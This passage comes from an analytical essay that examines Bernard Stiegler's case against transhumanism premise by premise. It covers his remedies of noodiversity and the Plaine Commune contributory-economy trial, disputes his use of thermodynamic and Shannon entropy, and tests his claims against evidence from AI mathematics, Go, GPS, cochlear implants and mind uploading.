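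But an exorganism is a group, and much digital infrastructure belongs to no single group. Payment networks, cloud servers and technical standards connect firms and states that cannot easily leave them. Berry's term is useful for describing these systems and for showing the limits of personal choice, which transhumanists value so highly. A patient who can refuse an implant cannot individually refuse the network on which the local hospital runs. Berry is less convincing when he says that such systems impair or even destroy people's ability to perceive the computing around them. Few people notice how their city treats its water either, and this does not make them less intelligent.

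### Choosing without biology

Crabs inherit their claws, and those with bad claws leave fewer young, but no such process fits a smartphone to a child. Human biology does adapt to what people make, but slowly. Dairying populations, for example, took thousands of years to evolve the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Stiegler concludes that societies have to do the selecting themselves. They need rules that reduce the harm artificial organs do and increase the benefit, and the knowledge to tell harm from benefit. In a posthumous text, Stiegler (2021) describes this kind of evolution as a selection among possible futures, which people can make only because they anticipate those futures.

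However, a lack of knowledge is not always the problem. By the mid-1950s researchers had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but cigarette companies spent decades obstructing action. Stiegler, following Marx, says that classes fight over artificial organs in their own interests, but in discussing remedies he says much more about learning than about winning such fights.

His first remedy is noodiversity, a diversity of ways of thinking and kinds of knowledge, modeled on biodiversity. The reasoning resembles the case against relying on one crop. When blight reached Ireland in 1845, much of the population depended on a single variety of potato. If every doctor learned from the same implant, perhaps none would notice its mistakes. Stiegler therefore wanted societies to look after their languages, archives and local skills. In *The "question concerning technology" and the ordeal of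 truth*, a late text published by Biennale Warszawa, he also called for a new foundation for theoretical computer science.

His institute, IRI, now applies the idea to language models. Its *Rapport d'activités 2025* cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who trained successive models on the output of earlier ones. Rare cases disappeared first, and the text eventually became gibberish. Other researchers have since avoided this collapse by keeping human writing in the training data, so the experiment supports only the claim that such models need varied human writing.

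Noodiversity also needs a standard besides diversity. The belief that vaccines cause autism adds to the variety of human opinion, but Stiegler's requirement that others who know the field accept a claim would exclude it. Their testing, more than diversity, then determines which claims count as knowledge, and it often reduces variety, as when chemists settled on one periodic table.

### The trial in Plaine Commune

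The second remedy is what Stiegler called a contributory economy, built around the income for learning that he modelled on French support for performers. People would renew their right to this income by using what they had learned in intermittent jobs.

Stiegler wanted to try this in Plaine Commune, the group of towns around Saint-Denis, and the project had official backing. In May 2016 Emmanuel Macron, then a minister, wrote to Plaine Commune's president, Patrick Braouezec, to request a pilot with IRI, according to IRI's *Rapport Activités 2017* (2018). IRI's *Rapport d'activité 2018* (2019) lists the telecoms company Orange and the software firm Dassault Systèmes as partners. But Braouezec says in Makery's *For a "disruption, European style"* (2016) that the project needed €300,000 just to begin research and might not get it. A temporary grant paid for early fieldwork, but IRI then found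 no public funding for the doctorates it had planned.

The work on small children and screens lasted longest. It grew out of Bossière's clinic at the Pierre Sémard health centre, which kept going through staff departures, strikes and lockdowns, according to Revue Politique. From 2022, IRI and the city of Saint-Denis ran nine-session courses for 55 childcare and health workers and 34 parents. Before the courses, 65% of the health professionals and 80% of the families said they did not know enough to deal with the problem. Afterwards, 90% of all participants felt well enough equipped, and many reported less screen time at home. These figures come from IRI and rely on participants' self-reports, and IRI mentions no comparison group. A more demanding study of 290 families with children under three is in preparation with the local hospital.

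In July 2025, the French government banned screens for under-threes in all nurseries and other childcare settings. IRI regards the ban as a vindication. The ban also shows that a society can choose among artificial organs by decree, but it does not apply at home, where IRI thinks that simply telling parents what to do has little effect.

The economic side went badly. Plaine Commune had a local currency, the eco, with 650 individual members and 105 businesses. Members made about 50 transactions a week, averaging 10.75 ecos each, or less than one eco per member a week. The scheme also paid small rewards, such as 10 ecos for having an appliance repaired and 5 for joining a neighbourhood cooking group. The cooking groups had modest success, with 128 people making nearly 1,000 portions for €0.70 to €2 each. Then the body in charge of the 2024 Olympic legacy stopped its funding, and a court put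 the organization behind the currency into liquidation in December 2025.

Nobody in Plaine Commune has yet received a contributory income, which IRI still presents as a proposal. IRI now wants to spend less on currency and more on courses and a fund to support the people who take them. It says current French law would require the fund to pay them through employment contracts, although the income was meant to pay people for learning outside employment.

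## The argument against transhumanism, premise by premise

Stiegler never set out his case against transhumanism step by step. Most of it is in the first Nanjing lecture of 2016 and the last of 2018, "The Future of Neurotechnology", among remarks on Heidegger, Proust and gut bacteria. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Artificial organs can heal or harm, so people need some way of selecting among them.
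2. Transhumanism is marketing that hands this selection to the market.
3. The market selects by calculation alone, which raises entropy.
4. Implants and automated services replace learning, so people lose the ability to think. Stiegler calls this de-noetization.

Stiegler concludes that selection by the market is "absolutely illegitimate, for reasons that are not ethical but systemic". He thinks that a society which chooses its organs this way destroys the knowledge it depends on, whether or not anyone is guilty of vanity or of playing God. "Illegitimate" is still a moral word, so he implicitly assumes that this knowledge is worth keeping, but few transhumanists would deny that.

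Stiegler declined to judge implants good or bad in themselves. In the sixth lecture of 2019, he added that people have augmented themselves for millennia and that "there can in principle be no objection" to their continuing. His condition, which he wanted to write into law, was that augmentation must give people knowledge and not take it away. He saw two difficulties with this condition. Some people would give up knowledge willingly, as addicts do, and not everyone would have access to the augmentations that teach. He suggested that a new class struggle might break out over this, but did not pursue the question.

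Transhumanists can accept the first premise, since their own Declaration warns of serious risks from new technologies, but they have good reason to dispute the others.

### Do transhumanists want the market to choose?

Some transhumanists are libertarians. Mróz (2019), in *A Stieglerianesque Critique of Transhumanisms*, names Ronald Bailey and Glenn Reynolds, who hold that the free market best protects the right to enhancement. Mróz's main example is Zoltan Istvan, who ran for president in 2016 and toured America in a coffin-shaped "Immortality Bus". Istvan did not expect to win and wanted attention for the cause, so it is fair to call his campaign "marketing". He also thought that Silicon Valley's leaders seemed "a lot nicer" than earlier elites and would make wealth trickle down faster.

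Stiegler had people like this in mind when he spoke in Paris in 2016. In remarks Mróz quotes, he called it a delusion to let the market decide which innovations survive, and predicted a "neo-Darwinism" dividing those able to live forever from everyone else. But as Mróz observes, Stiegler did not distinguish between currents of transhumanism, and the distinction matters a great deal here. James Hughes, a sociologist who helped run the World Transhumanist Association, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for public regulation of enhancement and universal access to it. In the association's internal surveys from around that time, more than 40% of members favored this left-wing version and only about 20% the libertarian one.

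Allen Buchanan, whose book on enhancement Stiegler cites in the 2018 lecture, fits the premise even less well. In *Better than Human* he treats enhancement as a matter of public policy, like schooling or vaccination. He argues that an enhancement that makes people more productive also benefits their neighbours, so governments have a reason to pay for it. He also warns that if governments refuse to discuss enhancements openly, these will arrive "through the back door", as medicines that healthy people start to take. With Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, he proposed an international institute that would reward inventors for getting their products to the poor and could, as a last resort, license a product if its owner kept the price too high.

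Stiegler says he answered Buchanan in his Berkeley lecture, but a summary of the lecture, *Theories of Technology and the Production of Value from Everyday Life*, does not mention Buchanan. The summary reports Stiegler's view that putting thought into outside objects is itself human enhancement. It also faults him for neglecting power, particularly the question of who controls the digital archives that now hold people's memories. By 2018 Stiegler had plenty to say about power, but he attributed to transhumanists in general a view that many of them reject.

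Stiegler could have made a better argument about money. A health service can choose only among devices that somebody has built, and investors decide much of what gets built, whatever Hughes or Buchanan would prefer. But investors don't decide alone. The American military's research agency helped pay for the memory experiments on epilepsy patients, and regulators can keep an implant off the market.

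### Entropy in physics

Rudolf Clausius coined the word "entropy" in 1865 for a quantity that shows which way heat will flow. When a body at absolute temperature T takes in heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T. Suppose 2,100 joules pass from a large tank of hot water at 350 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin. The water loses 6 units of entropy (2,100/350) and the room gains 7 (2,100/300), so the total rises by 1. If the heat flowed back by itself, the total would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. The total energy stays the same, but once the water and the room are equally warm, there is no temperature difference left to run an engine.

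Living things build and maintain order without breaking this law. Erwin Schrödinger explained in *What Is Life?* (1944) that they do so by exporting disorder to their surroundings as heat and waste. He said that an organism feeds on "negative entropy", which others shortened to "negentropy". Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist, applied the second law to industry in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). A factory turns coal and rich ore into warm air and scattered scrap. The energy and copper still exist, but they are much harder to use again.

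Stiegler relies on all three men, but nothing in their work singles out the market. Soviet planners drained most of the Aral Sea without a market economy. Tools chosen by a village council after long debate would also produce waste heat and probably some scrap. No one can check his claim that entropy is rising rapidly across the biosphere, either. Montévil (2021), in *Entropies and the Anthropocene crisis*, is sympathetic to Stiegler and wants to make his idea more exact, but warns that the Earth is far from equilibrium and that its entropy is "not well defined". Physicists can compare similar processes in one place, such as two engines, but they cannot calculate a total for the planet.

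Alombert explains in *Entropie, ecologie, economie nell'era 'Entropocene'* that Stiegler thought entropy was rising at three levels: thermodynamic, biological, and informational or psychosocial. His case against transhumanism depends on the psychosocial level, where he feared that standard products would make people think alike. He called this kind of loss "anthropy", and the order and diversity that human knowledge creates "neganthropy".

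### Ten books

At this level Stiegler's wording conflicts with the best-known measure of information. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a set of possibilities as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each one and the result is in bits. It measures how uncertain an observer is before learning the outcome.

If a town's readers are split evenly among ten books, H is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If a recommendation system then sends 91% of them to one book and 1% to each of the other nine, the favourite contributes 0.12 bits and the other nine together contribute 0.60, so H falls to 0.72. The town's reading has become much less diverse and its entropy has fallen, whereas Stiegler would say that its entropy had risen. Ecologists use the same formula as an index of biodiversity, and their index also falls when variety is lost. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and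 the Technological Singularity* (2024) states more generally that a highly ordered, low-entropy state contains less information than a disordered one.

In his fifth lecture of 2019, Stiegler complains that Shannon, the cybernetics pioneer Norbert Wiener and the physicist Léon Brillouin used the terms in almost opposite ways, and that popular writers then made "a real mess" of them. He prefers "anti-entropy", which he takes from Francis Bailly and Giuseppe Longo. They use it for the continual rebuilding of organization in a living body, as when a wound heals. Shannon's theory treats a message as the same whatever carries it, but a cell is inseparable from its material. Stiegler introduces neganthropy because he thinks human life, which also depends on artificial organs, needs a further concept.

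This is a reasonable answer to the example of the books. Readers who picked their books by rolling a ten-sided die would also score 3.32 bits, but that would not amount to a flourishing literary culture. Shannon's measure does not reflect whether people understood what they read or argued about it afterwards.

But this answer undermines Stiegler's strongest claim, made in 2018, that selection by the market leads "inevitably" to more entropy. He cited Clausius in the next sentence, but if anthropy is different from Clausius's entropy, the second law gives no reason to expect it to rise. He would need a way to measure anthropy, or at least evidence that it rises more under markets than under other arrangements. In "Escaping the Anthropocene", Stiegler grants that measuring negentropy is a problem and that its definition always depends on an observer. He was also careless with the physics. In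 the sixth lecture of 2019, he calls Shannon's H identical to the Boltzmann constant, which is a fixed number relating temperature to energy, whereas H changes with the probabilities.

Stiegler could have made the testable claim that markets reduce variety, without invoking entropy. The results would probably be mixed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let some 14,000 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. When participants could see what others had downloaded, the hits became bigger and the flops did worse. Nobody paid for the songs, so downloads became more concentrated because of imitation, not prices. Stiegler's complaint seems to fit popularity rankings better than markets themselves.

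### The extropians' version

The extropians also claimed to fight entropy. In the 1990s, Max More defined extropy by a list of goods that included intelligence, information, vitality and, in some versions, diversity. Stiegler could have accepted most of the list. More took greater care than Stiegler on one point, since he presented extropy as a metaphor and did not try to derive his politics from thermodynamics.

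Stiegler and More disagreed about limits and about who should choose. More's early principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", an idea he took from Hayek's account of markets. Stiegler thought that life could postpone entropy but never defeat it, and that people had to decide together what to protect in the meantime. Physics supports Stiegler on the consequences of expansion. As *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, the more people reduce entropy locally, the more it increases elsewhere. That applies equally to Stiegler's schools and libraries, so it is a reason for restraint but doesn't show whether markets or assemblies choose better.

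### Can an algorithm change course?

Stiegler distrusts calculation because he thinks the function of reason is to produce bifurcations, which algorithms cannot do. In mathematics, a bifurcation is a point where a small change makes a system behave in a new way, as when a ruler squeezed from both ends bows to one side. Stiegler uses the word for a change of course that nobody could have calculated from what came before, because it alters the rules of calculation. If he is right, a society that leaves its choices to algorithms can only continue in the direction it is already going.

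Vanvlasselaer's master's thesis, *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025), otherwise follows Stiegler closely but calls this claim a very weak link in Stiegler's theory. Vanvlasselaer thinks it may hold for classical programs, which follow rules that somebody wrote, but is probably wrong for neural networks. He argues that Stiegler seems to ground bifurcation in consciousness, and that on the functionalist view consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of, so a large enough network might be conscious. The objection depends on an unsettled question, and perhaps on a misreading, since in the Nanjing lectures Stiegler ties reason much more to writing and institutions than to consciousness.

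Mathematics provides better evidence, because people can check a proof without deciding whether its author is conscious. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. AI has since solved problems that had been open for decades.

Stiegler might have replied that a proof stays within accepted axioms and so changes no rules. But by that standard, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and nearly everything else mathematicians do would not count as reason at its best either. If their work does count, machines can now do some of what he reserved for people. People had posed all these problems, however, so the results do not show that machines can decide what is worth proving.

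### Who learns, and who sets the ends

The last premise, that implants and automated services replace learning, is true of some technologies and false of others. Stiegler's example is an implant to speed up fighter pilots' reactions, for which he gives no source. Cochlear implants are a better test because hundreds of thousands of people have them. Adults who get one often hear something like beeps or robotic speech at first and need months of practice to follow a conversation. The implant restores hearing only because the brain learns to use it, as Stiegler says of reading.

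Vanvlasselaer gives satellite navigation as an everyday example of de-noetization and says that relying on it causes parts of the brain, notably the hippocampus, to waste away. The evidence is suggestive but does not establish this. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used GPS most had the worst spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later they retested only 13 of the drivers, and memory had declined most in the heaviest GPS users. They tested memory and did not show that anyone's hippocampus had shrunk.

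The game of Go offers evidence against Stiegler's view. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo beat the best human players, professionals began to make better and more original moves. They had studied what the programs did and tried it themselves. By Stiegler's reasoning, AlphaGo should have made players more alike and less thoughtful, because a commercial company built it.

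Without entropy, his argument depends on who learns when a new artificial organ arrives and who decides what it is for. The Go players learned because they wanted to play well and already knew enough to judge the machine's moves. A driver who only wants to get home has no such reason to study the route, and a company that charges for directions has little reason to teach it, since drivers who learned it might stop paying. If many kinds of knowledge went like this, people could eventually lose the ability to tell a good implant from a bad one, and buyers' choices would then be a poor way to select among implants. This is weaker than saying it will "inevitably" happen, but much easier to believe.

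### The argument from imperfection

In the closing lecture of 2018, Stiegler also makes a shorter argument that does not depend on entropy. Because people depend on tools that can harm as well as help, they have to think about how to use them. Thinking therefore begins in a *défaut*, a French word for both a flaw and a lack. Transhumanism promises to make up for this flaw and, in his words, "resembles a discourse on the perfect human". If it succeeded, people would no longer have a reason to think.

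Stiegler conflates the general condition of needing artificial organs and having to learn to use them with particular defects such as cataracts or dementia. Curing dementia would not abolish thinking. Transhumanists can add that they do not expect to reach perfection. Max More listed "perpetual progress" among his principles and rejected the idea of a final, perfect state. A woman with an excellent memory and three hundred years to live would still disagree with other people and face problems she could not solve, very likely harder ones than before.

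Even David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, has an answer in his proposal for "gradients of bliss". People would always feel well, but they would feel less well when something went wrong, so they would still have a reason to fix it. It is unclear whether that would be enough to make anyone think hard. Stiegler's argument has some force against Pearce, but very little against people who want better eyesight or a longer life.

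Stiegler also charges that anyone who starts from a fixed idea of "the human", even to surpass it, will "always be on the verge of designating sub-humans". The charge has some historical support. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Transhumanists usually reply that they care about sentience, not species membership, and their Declaration supports the well-being of humans, animals and any future artificial minds. Buchanan addressed the worry in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). He argued that being a person is a threshold, so someone far above it has no higher moral status than someone just past it. He admitted that enhanced people might still treat others badly.

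The charge also applies to Stiegler. He writes of a "de-noetized humanity" and hopes for a new figure called Neganthropos, and a reader could easily use these terms to rank people by how well they think. He guards against this by including himself among those who fall short, saying that we "think only by intermittences" and that nobody is yet fully human. A transhumanist could accept this attractive idea without changing their position.

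### Mind uploading

The Nanjing lectures barely touch on mind uploading, the hope of copying a person's mind into a computer, but Mróz extends the critique to it. He thinks uploading assumes that a mind can leave its body as a ball can move from one box to another. He finds this assumption in Descartes and traces uploading's appeal to religion. He objects that neurons run throughout the body and that people learn to think from other people, with the help of things like notebooks. He says a computer would have to encode the entire universe and its social realities to reproduce a mind.

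One of his examples is weak. He cites a 2007 report in *The Lancet* as describing a man of 44 who lived normally without 90% of his brain. The report describes a civil servant whose brain was severely compressed by fluid, and does not include the claim that 90% of it was missing. The man had a family and a job, but scored 75 on an IQ test.

Mróz also underrates his opponents. Most defenders of uploading are functionalists, not followers of Descartes. They think a mind is a pattern of activity that needs some physical system to run on, though not necessarily a brain. And a copied mind would not need a copy of the universe if it could still talk to the same friends and read the same books. Still, Mróz draws out a consequence of Stiegler's theory that Stiegler did not state. If part of a person's memory is in notebooks, tools and other people, then even a perfect brain scan would miss part of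 that person, and the copy would depend on whoever controlled its access to the rest.
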